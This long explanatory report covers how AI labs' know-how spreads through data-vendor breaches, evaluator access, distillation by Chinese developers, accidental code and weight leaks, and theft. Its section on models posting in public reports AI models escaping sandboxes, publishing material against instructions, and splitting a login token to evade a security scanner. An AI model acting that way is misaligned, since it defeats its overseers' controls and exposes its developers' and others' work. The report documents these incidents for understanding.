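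It remains unclear what the hackers learned about the labs. Reports that they obtained customers' datasets and details of secret projects are unconfirmed, according to Nolan. Mercor would not say whether anyone had taken customer or contractor data, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reports that at least seven class-action lawsuits concern the personal data of current and former contractors. The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed screenshots of workers' computers. If so, some of the screenshots could show a client's tasks or scoring guides.

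After a breach at Mercor, Meta paused its work with the company, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Meta had reportedly not returned by July. But Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 reached $614 million, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from model developers, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). In November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, reports PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). That was twice its valuation before the breach.

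Scale's largest customer decided to leave when one of that customer's competitors bought a stake in Scale, while Mercor seems to have lost only one major customer after hackers got into its systems. Mercor's other lab customers may have found that little of their information had leaked, or they may have had no equally good supplier to switch to.

### Disputes between vendors and sales to China

Know-how also moves between vendors. TechCrunch reported that Scale sued Mercor and a former Scale employee in September 2025, alleging that he had taken more than 100 confidential documents with him. Mercor replied that it had no interest in Scale's trade secrets and had never opened the files. The lawsuit mainly concerned Scale's plans for winning and serving customers, which are much less useful to a lab trying to catch up than another lab's training instructions.

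A later dispute was about customers in China. China's six largest AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies, according to a Forbes report summarised in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. That figure covers much more than training environments, for which there is no separate estimate. ChinaTalk found at least nine American companies that help Chinese labs in this way.

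In December 2026 the founders of the data vendors Scale and Micro1 criticised Mercor for its sales to Chinese customers. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, denied helping those customers copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and said the customers brought in less than 1% of revenue, according to Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. His critics had a commercial interest in the accusation. But Mercor is seeking Chinese model developers as clients and plans to open an Asian office, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

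None of these reports shows that a vendor resold one lab's scoring guide to another. A Chinese developer may still benefit a lot from buying from people who gained their skills on frontier labs' projects.

### What evaluators need to see

Evaluators include government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, non-profits such as METR, and companies such as Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities. They often test models before release, and labs want to hide much of the information evaluators need.

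Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, describe what a thorough evaluation may require. Evaluators need to know which version of the model they are testing, since a lab could otherwise submit one version and sell another. They may need a version without safety training, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have carried out a dangerous request. Access to the weights and internal calculations allows more powerful tests than reading the model's answers does.

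Evaluators can also save work if they see the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers. Suppose a model picks the right option on a multiple-choice question 70% of the time. An evaluator who sees the probabilities can read off that figure, but one who sees only the chosen option would have to ask the question about 100 times to estimate it to within nine percentage points. However, outsiders can use the same probabilities to work out parts of a model's design.

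Access to training data helps evaluators interpret a model's results. Researchers were impressed when GPT-4 drew a unicorn using TikZ, a drawing language for scientific documents. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an online forum had collected many TikZ drawings of animals. Without seeing the training data, an outsider can't tell how much GPT-4 relied on examples like these.

Evaluators mostly use the lab's ordinary online service, sometimes with free credits or higher limits. They see little more than a customer does and can learn little about training methods. But they may learn what a model can do months before its release, and someone who tests several labs' models can compare them. With deeper access, an evaluator could also learn how a model was designed and trained, and would take that knowledge to the next assignment.

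Evaluators can be hacked too. METR disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key to its account for publicly available models and used $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks before anyone noticed, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to trick its staff, perhaps to reach unreleased models. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and hired a head of security. Labs have reason to take this risk seriously, since a Mistral model has already leaked through an outside partner.

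### Protecting both sides

Evaluators have secrets of their own. A lab that sees the test questions can train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score then means little. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars recognised the official emissions test and behaved differently during it. They call the general difficulty a mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. P_M is what the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E and R_M are the same things in the other direction. The problem exists when

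P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

which means that each side needs something the other wants to hide. A lab may not care about the test questions themselves, for example, but may want to watch the evaluator's activity for security reasons, and would see the questions as a result.

One solution is a neutral intermediary who sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but both sides have to trust the intermediary, and the lab has to give up some control. The intermediary also becomes another outsider who knows the lab's secrets.

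Cryptography could reduce the need for trust. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A lab could use one to keep a model's weights secret while showing that this particular model produced a test result. The proposals that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed protect the lab but assume it can see the whole test. They knew of no work that would let a lab prove it had not recorded an evaluator's questions.

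Confidential computing, which runs programs in protected areas of a chip called secure enclaves, could hide the model's weights from the evaluator and the test questions from the lab. Researchers have demonstrated this only for standard tests, and the evaluator could still see the model's architecture. Open-ended investigations, in which evaluators follow up odd behaviour and change their methods as they go, would be much harder to run this way.

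Some labs would like evaluators to be more open with them. After METR's predecessor tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic's staff said they could have helped it find more problems if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept this point but would rather give evaluators more information about the model, even if the evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the lab already knows. An evaluator who depends on the lab's advice may look only where the lab suggests.

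### Evaluators inside the labs

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators who work inside a lab can question researchers, follow decisions as they happen and notice problems that no outside test would find. They also pick up tacit knowledge, which encryption can't protect, much as employees do.

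Confidentiality for embedded evaluators must therefore depend largely on rules about people. An evaluator could work only on the lab's computers, and the evaluation company could assign different staff to each lab and require a waiting period before anyone moves to a competitor. The hardest question is who controls publication, because a lab that can remove anything it considers confidential can also remove embarrassing findings. A fairer rule would let the lab remove technical details but not conclusions, and have an independent person settle disputes.

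Turning evaluators away would prevent some leaks, but probably not many, because few of them see a lab's methods today. Data vendors give far more outsiders a view of what labs are teaching their models, even if most of them see only a small piece of any project. The Next Web reports that a single class action over the Mercor breach covers more than 40,000 people. Foody told Reuters that many labs wanted to hire their own data workers for better security, although he also sells a service for recruiting them. A lab's employees can write scoring guides and grade answers, but they can't give the public an independent account of whether its models are safe.

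## How much can be learned by querying a rival's model?

A follower can buy access to a frontier lab's model and train its own model on the answers, without any contact with the lab's staff or suppliers. This technique, called distillation, works well for skills that are visible in the answers, such as solving a mathematics problem or repairing a program, but it doesn't reveal how the lab produced those skills.

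### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. Suppose a company wants its model to write better code. It first collects prompts, perhaps 100,000 programming tasks, then sends them to the teacher and records the answers. It runs the resulting programs and throws away those that fail. Finally, it trains the student to predict the remaining answers, one token at a time. For a prompt x and an answer consisting of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces the error

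L = − Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. If that probability is 0.1, the token adds 2.3 to the error. If it is 0.8, the token adds only 0.22.

Labs routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, makes its cheap, fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models (Helen Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Academic researchers also distil commercial models, and labs mostly accept this as long as the result doesn't compete with their products.

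A model trained on a rival model's outputs picks up that model's style, formats and ways of working through a problem. Its developers learn much less about how to build such a model. A thousand correct proofs don't show which rewards the rival lab used in training, how it cleaned its data, or how it kept a training run stable on thousands of chips. A model trained only to imitate another also has little chance of surpassing it.

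A follower can also have the teacher score the student's own answers, then use those scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. Recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one, so the student could surpass the teacher on some tasks, but only while the scores remain reliable.

In its R1 paper, DeepSeek measured how much a smaller model gains from training on a stronger model's answers. It trained Qwen-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. The trained model solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics competition on the first attempt, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. When DeepSeek instead trained Qwen-32B with reinforcement learning and without R1's answers, the model solved only 47.0%.

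A rival would probably gain less from the same number of answers from Claude or GPT. DeepSeek's student model could learn from R1's full reasoning, while OpenAI and Anthropic normally show customers only a summary of their models' reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, the full reasoning is especially valuable as training data because it can contain information that the final answer omits.

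### The campaigns Anthropic reported

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs used resellers that run networks of accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers.

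Anthropic said it had identified the labs with high confidence from internet addresses, the technical data attached to requests, and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic traced the data to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and compared the campaign's timing with MiniMax's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

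All three labs wanted Claude's most distinctive skills, such as programming and using software tools. DeepSeek also used Claude, the teacher model, as a judge by having it grade answers against a scoring guide.

The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published that September, are much larger and cover more labs.

| | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
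|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure |
| Zhipu | not named | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

The periods in the table differ, so it doesn't show a rate of growth. Not every exchange became training material. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, passed off its answers as their own models' work, and saved at least some of these exchanges for training.

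Even these volumes are much smaller than the text a model needs for its main training, so distillation can't replace that phase. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges reported in February amount to 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of what Moonshot used to train Kimi K2. After the main training, much less data can make a large difference, as DeepSeek's 800,000 examples did. The 150,000 exchanges first attributed to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of that number, but the 12.1 million it allegedly generated in two weeks of July are about 15 times that number.

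According to Anthropic, Alibaba also used Claude as a research assistant to help build training environments and infrastructure and to work on new model designs. This can give a follower some engineering help that imitation doesn't provide, although the advice comes from Claude's general knowledge and not from Anthropic's private methods.

### Replies and missing evidence

Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. In September 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce called the American allegations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the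 United States, and accused Washington of a double standard. The American labs agree that the technique is common but object to fake accounts and broken contracts.

In July, US officials claimed that Moonshot's new Kimi K3 model relied on stolen technology. Researchers objected that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm that Moonshot had distilled K3 (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). Two months later, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI had found related activity by more than 15,000 users since July and linked a core group of them to Moonshot.

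Similar answers from two models don't settle such a dispute, because a model can pick up another's phrases from text on the public internet. Account records are better evidence. Anthropic has published a specific description of its records but not the records themselves, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Even the records would show only who sent the requests, not how much the student model improved. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these labs collected, but it gives no figures.

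### Toner's testimony

Toner is interim executive director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She told the senators in April 2026 that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models. But she thought distillation was unlikely to be the only reason, or even the main one, that they could follow American labs so closely. She considered other factors, lawful and unlawful, at least as important. Chinese scientists and engineers are innovative, she said, and American labs are vulnerable to hackers and to their own staff.

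She divided what a lab has to protect into the finished model, its algorithms, its training data and its hardware. Distillation helps a follower mainly with training data. It can't provide the model's weights, and it lets a developer speed up or skip only some phases of the work. Departing researchers, by contrast, often take algorithmic secrets with them.

Anthropic had argued in February that the Chinese labs' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models. It also supports export controls on chips, and it presented distillation as evidence that those controls work better than they seem to. Toner spoke five months before Anthropic published its larger figures, which make it harder to believe that the labs gained little from distillation. Toner could still be right, because nobody has measured how much distillation contributed compared with the labs' own research.

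Toner made seven recommendations. She advised Congress against measures aimed only at distillation, since these could restrict how American companies sell their products or take staff away from detecting cyberattacks. She wanted the government and the labs to share more threat intelligence, and the Justice Department to confirm that labs may cooperate on defence without breaking competition law. She also thought labs needed clearer rights to vet and monitor people with access to important secrets, though not general measures against foreign staff. She wanted investigators to find out whether Chinese companies coordinate their campaigns. Her other two recommendations were to protect employees who report dangerous practices and to press labs to improve their cybersecurity.

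She also warned labs not to use the protection of secrets as an excuse to hide risks. They could disclose what dangerous things a model can do, which goals they train it to follow, why they consider their safeguards sufficient, and how far AI has taken over their own research. In her view, very little of this would help a competitor build a model.

### Defences while a model is on sale

A lab can't sell access to a model without sending out the answers a distiller wants. OpenAI's service agreement generally forbids customers to use its models' answers to develop competing models, according to International Business Times UK. The rule gives OpenAI grounds to close an account, but it does little to deter a foreign company that hides behind a reseller.

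Identity checks make it harder for followers to hide. Anthropic can demand proof of identity when it suspects resale or use from a country it doesn't serve. But resellers use false identities, stolen cards and stolen login keys, and a follower may not need an account at all. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude that intermediaries had saved. It also says MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect such transcripts.

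Labs can also look for suspicious patterns across requests. A request to analyse a company's sales figures looks ordinary until hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of nearly identical ones. Anthropic says its filter wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of cases (The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*). At that rate, a service with 100 million harmless requests a day could wrongly flag up to 100,000 of them. Since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, even when the customer is legitimate, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

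An earlier safeguard in Anthropic's Fable 5 model changed the answers to suspicious requests without telling the user. According to WinBuzzer (2026), Anthropic apologised for this in June 2026 and made the model switch visibly to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Hiding such a safeguard makes it harder to evade but can mislead honest researchers about what the model can do.

Hiding a model's reasoning withholds the most valuable training material but still gives customers the answer. But the 2026 paper *Stolen Thoughts* showed that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning through normal access, according to The Stack's *Might Chinese labs have uncovered this reasoning-block decryption method first?*. Joachim Schaeffer, a co-author, said the behaviour of the Chinese models they examined was consistent with distillation, but that "there's no proof".

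Both companies have since strengthened this defence. OpenAI reports that in an internal test, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic estimates in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) that its new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%.

These are early figures from companies assessing their own work. According to Clubic, Anthropic admits it doesn't know how long its defences will hold. The exchanges that still get through could also be enough to help a rival. If Anthropic had cut Alibaba's 151 million exchanges by 99%, 1.5 million would have remained, almost twice as many examples as DeepSeek used to train its student model.

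Distillers can also move to a model with weaker protection. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking skills, then gave up and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's leading model. In late October The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had switched to GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its defences. The report relied on anonymous sources, and no public technical evidence confirms it. If the report is right, one lab's defences protect its own model but do much less to slow distillers.

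Withholding a model altogether is more effective. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it hadn't offered to the general public. But a lab that withholds a model gives up sales, and followers can still learn from the models it does sell.

### OpenAI and Cursor

A lab can also cut off a single customer it doesn't trust. In August 2026 SpaceX completed its purchase of the company behind Cursor, a popular programming tool, for $60 billion in shares, according to Reuters reporters Shah and Kalia. SpaceX already owned xAI, which competes with OpenAI. On 28 August OpenAI announced that it would end the contract that let Cursor offer OpenAI's models, and proposed 12 November as the last day.

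OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company decided not to give Cursor any future models because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. OpenAI said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also felt a greater responsibility for how customers would use its forthcoming Astra model. The Cursor contract allowed OpenAI to cancel only for a limited time after a change of owner, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed so that developers would have time to adapt.

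OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of distillation in the announcement. It also had a commercial reason to withdraw, because doing so strengthens the position of its competing programming tool, Codex, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). The cut-off is incomplete, because developers with their own OpenAI accounts can still use supported OpenAI models inside Cursor.

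## What have labs let slip by accident or through people they trusted?

Labs have accidentally exposed product code and internal plans, and people they trusted have leaked model weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can use the weights immediately. Product code shows how a product works but not how the lab trained the model inside it, and plans show only what a lab intends to do. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also reported a new kind of leak, in which models undergoing internal testing posted technical material on public websites.

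### Meta's LLaMA

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. It published a paper describing them, but offered the weights only to people at research institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations, who had to apply and accept a non-commercial licence. On 3 March someone posted a link to the models on the message board 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023).

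The link led to a torrent, a form of file sharing in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so there is no central copy to delete. Users soon also posted the weights on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta asked for their removal. Vice reported that one GitHub repository went offline after Meta made a copyright complaint, and that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned users against uploading the weights. These measures made the files a little harder to find, but Meta could no longer recall them.

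LLaMA beat GPT-3 on all 20 tasks compared, DeepMind's Chinchilla on 19 and Google's PaLM on 18, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. When Cottier looked in the November before the leak, the public probably could not yet download any model clearly better than GPT-3. LLaMA was still not the best model of its time, and OpenAI released GPT-4 less than two weeks after the leak.

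Two techniques let people with little money work with the weights. One is quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. Using half a byte per weight instead of two shrinks the smallest LLaMA model from 14 gigabytes to 3.5, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory, and makes its answers only slightly worse.

The other, LoRA, makes further training cheaper. Microsoft researchers had published it in 2021. Much of a language model consists of square grids of numbers, and ordinary training adjusts all of them. With LoRA, a developer leaves a grid W unchanged and trains two thin grids, A and B, whose product is added to it:

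W′ = W + AB

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If A is 4,096 by 8 and B is 8 by 4,096, they contain 65,536 in total, about 0.4% as many. The developer therefore needs much less memory for training and can share the result as a small file.

Within weeks people were running LLaMA on ordinary processors, without specialised AI chips. Stanford researchers used distillation from one of OpenAI's models to make Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions. Another university group made Vicuna from the 13-billion-weight LLaMA model and claimed it had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, although the test was informal and used GPT-4 as the judge. *Google’s Internal Memo*, from Continuous Delivery 2.0, summarises an internal memo in which a Google engineer listed such projects.

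### What the LLaMA leak changed

The leak revealed little about how to build a language model, because Meta had already described LLaMA's design and named the sources of its training text. It mainly changed who could experiment with the model. Hobbyists and small companies that Meta would probably have turned down now had the same weights as approved researchers. They published what they learned about running and adapting the model, and Meta and its competitors could read it too.

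The leak's effect is easy to overstate. The groups behind Alpaca and Vicuna worked at universities, so they could have applied to Meta for the weights. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, whose weights most people and companies could download and use commercially. If Meta would have done this without the leak, the leak gave the public access to weights of this kind about four and a half months early. But the enthusiasm that followed the leak may have encouraged Meta to release Llama 2 openly, in which case the leak had a larger effect. We can't tell which is true from the order of events alone.

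Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, in an article about security at AI labs, credit the leak with "sparking a wave of open LLM innovation". They also mention speculation that the leak was a deliberate way to avoid accountability, but offer no evidence for it. Ladish was alarmed at the time and told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Meta evidently did not consider such risks serious enough to restrict access to its next model.

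### Mistral's early-access customer

In January 2024 a model called Miqu-1-70B appeared online without announcement and attracted attention after someone shared it on 4chan. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon blamed the leak on an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", VentureBeat reported. Some users had suspected that Mistral leaked the model deliberately, since the company was known for releasing models with little fanfare.

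Mistral had given a few customers the weights so that it could start working with them quickly. The leaked copy was quantised and had a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company recognise its own model or trace a particular copy. The watermark did not stop anyone from using the model. Mensch made little effort to get it back, and suggested that the person who had uploaded it to Hugging Face credit Mistral.

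He could be relaxed because it was an old model, which Mistral had built by training Meta's Llama 2 further. Even so, The Decoder reported that it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, in most early user tests. In some, it also beat Mistral Medium, which the company sold only as a service.

Competitors may have learned slightly more about methods from Miqu than from LLaMA. Llama 2 was public, so they could compare Miqu with it and see roughly how much Mistral's training had added. The comparison showed that Llama 2 could be made much better, but not which data or settings Mistral had used.

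A lab can prevent partners from leaking a model's weights by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting partners only send requests to the model. Volkov and colleagues consider that too restrictive for outside safety auditors, who often need deeper access. They propose that auditors work in secure reading rooms, where they hand in their phones, or on laptops with no way to copy files. These precautions protect weights much better than know-how, because an auditor couldn't memorize 70 billion weights but could remember a training method.

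### The source code of Claude Code

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code for the harness of its programming tool, Claude Code. The harness is the software around the Claude model that gives it instructions, lets it use other programs and limits what it may do. Claude Code's ability comes partly from the model and partly from this harness.

Before a company ships a closed product like Claude Code, a program usually compresses the readable source code and replaces meaningful names with short, meaningless ones. The program can also produce a source map, a file that links the compressed code to the original so that the company's programmers can find errors. Anthropic left the source map in version 2.1.88 of Claude Code when it uploaded the tool to npm, a public service for sharing software. On 31 March a security researcher, Chaofan Shou, noticed the file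 and announced it on X.

Anthropic accidentally exposed about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code in 1,900 files. People copied the files to several GitHub repositories within hours, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). Anthropic quickly withdrew the npm package, but users had already made more than 40,000 forks, or linked copies, of the code on GitHub (DeepLearning.AI, *Inside Claude Code*). Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach".

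Anthropic tried to remove the copies by sending GitHub a copyright notice that named one repository and nearly 100 of its forks. Ars Technica reported that because the notice claimed all or most of the forks infringed Anthropic's copyright, GitHub took down a network of about 8,100 repositories. Some were legitimate copies of code that Anthropic had made public. Anthropic said this was an accident, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic took down thousands of GitHub repos trying to yank its leaked* (2026), and the wrongly removed repositories were restored. Meanwhile, one programmer had used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the harness in another programming language. He said the new version kept the design without copying Anthropic's code.

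A competitor could see from the leaked harness how Anthropic divides up a long task, what instructions it gives the model and how it connects the model to other tools. These are inference insights, so even a small team could use them. The leak didn't include Claude's weights or show how Anthropic trained Claude to program well, so a rival using the same harness with a weaker model would get a worse product.

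Competitors also knew some of the design already, because outside developers had reverse-engineered Claude Code before the leak, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). The article describes the product roadmap as the main new information. Unreleased features in the code showed that Anthropic was working on longer independent tasks, better memory and cooperation between agents. An early version of the tool had also exposed its source code in February 2025, according to Nolan's *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (2026).

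Roy Paz, a security researcher at LayerX, thought someone at Anthropic had bypassed the normal release checks. Anthropic denied this. If Anthropic is right, the checks missed a file containing the full source code, more than a year after a similar mistake.

### Plans for Claude Mythos

Days before the Claude Code leak, Anthropic had exposed its plans for a new model. Its website publishing system made every uploaded file public unless someone changed the setting, and staff had apparently forgotten to change it for some documents. Anyone who knew how to query the system could retrieve them without a password. Scale AI had made a similar mistake with its customers' project instructions.

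*Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had left close to 3,000 unpublished files accessible. Most seemed to be unused images and logos, but they also included the plan for a private meeting with European chief executives and a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos. Fortune told Anthropic about the problem on 26 March, and the company closed access that day. Anthropic blamed "human error" and said the files were early drafts that didn't involve its core infrastructure or AI systems.

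According to the draft, Mythos was larger than Anthropic's Opus models and scored much better on programming, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. Anthropic had finished training it but considered it expensive to run and not ready for general release. Because it was so good at finding ways to attack software, the company planned to offer it first to organisations that could use it to strengthen their defences. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing a new model that represented "a step change" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*).

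Closing access stopped further downloads, but Anthropic couldn't undo what rivals had learned, which was that a larger model had brought substantial gains. That might encourage them to build larger models themselves, though they learned nothing about how to train one. Their advantage was also brief, because Anthropic published a detailed account of the model, with test results, 12 days later.

### The Google memo

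In early April 2023, a senior Google engineer, Luke Sernau, circulated a memo inside the company, according to Fortune (2023). He argued that Google and OpenAI had "no moat", meaning no lasting advantage over their competitors, and that both were losing ground to outside developers who shared their work openly. His main evidence was the rapid progress with LLaMA.

An anonymous person posted the memo on a public server of the chat service Discord. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. They said they had verified that it was genuine, although they disagreed with it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, later told The Verge that he thought the memo was real but did not accept its conclusions.

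Google couldn't realistically recall Sernau's text, which anyone could read in a few minutes. Competitors could learn from it that at least one senior engineer thought Google should worry more about open models, but the projects he described were already public. They couldn't learn what Google would do, since Sernau was giving only his own opinion. He was right that open developers would stay close behind. But Google and OpenAI still build some of the world's most capable models, so he probably underestimated the value of their computing power and private methods.

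### Models that post in public

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how one of the company's internal models published a training method against instructions. The model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to report its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit results to GitHub. It took about an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block such access, and then posted the method.

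The method, called PowerCool, changes how quickly the learning rate falls towards the end of training. The learning rate determines how strongly each batch of text changes the model's weights. In a power-law cooldown, it typically follows a rule such as

η = η₀ · rᵖ

where η₀ is the rate when the cooldown begins, r is the share of the cooldown still to come, and p controls the shape of the curve. With p = 1 the rate falls in a straight line and is at 50% of η₀ halfway through. With p = 1.2 it has already fallen to about 44%. A researcher could explain the idea in one sentence, and a competitor could test it by changing a line or two of code.

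OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it. The next six record-breaking entries all cited it, and together they cut the number of steps from 3,030 to 2,890. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect had set to work on the contest.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) shows why public posts are so useful to AI agents. The company let Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex make about 10,000 training runs. The agents were good at tuning and combining known methods, but none of their new ideas worked, and they needed other people's records to keep improving. Opus searched the contest's public submissions and reached 2,930 steps, beating what Prime Intellect called the human record of 2,990. OpenAI says that human record had also used PowerCool. Prime Intellect published these results in May, so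 others were building on the leaked method at least two months before OpenAI disclosed the leak.

It is unclear how much PowerCool would help a frontier lab. The contest uses a model with only 124 million weights, and a trick that saves steps at that size may do little for a model thousands of times larger. Later entries combined PowerCool with other changes, so their records don't show how much of the improvement came from it.

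Anthropic had reported similar behaviour in April, in its safety report on Mythos Preview. An employee had asked an earlier version of the model to prepare code-related material for internal use, and the model posted it publicly on GitHub. Anthropic didn't say what the material contained or how long it stayed online. In a separate test, researchers asked the model to escape from a sandbox and send them a message. It did both, then, without being asked, posted details of its escape method on several obscure public websites.

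Know-how can also move towards a lab this way. In another task, OpenAI's model found that other systems had submitted successful private solutions, and it tried to retrieve them from the computers that ran the evaluation. When a security scanner detected the login token it was using, the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running. After incidents like these, OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of its actions, because each step could look harmless on its own.

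## What has been stolen from AI companies?

In the best-documented theft from an AI company, Google engineer Linwei Ding took more than 2,000 pages about the company's chips and data-centre software. In other cases since 2023, a hacker read an internal OpenAI forum, xAI accused a departing engineer of taking its secrets to a rival, and prosecutors say an OpenAI engineer hid a recorder in a meeting room. No public case shows that anyone has built a frontier model with stolen know-how.

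### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

Ding came to the United States in 2010 to study for a master's degree and joined Google in 2019. He worked on software for the data centres where Google trains large models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023.

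Meanwhile, by June 2022, he was talking with a young Chinese company about becoming its chief technology officer. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* identifies the company as Rongshu. In 2023 he founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to develop systems for training large models. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about the talks or his own company.

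In November 2023 he presented Zhisuan in Beijing at an event that the investment firm MiraclePlus holds for start-ups in its training programme (The Wire China, *The Moonlighter*, 2026). A company document he circulated that month mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

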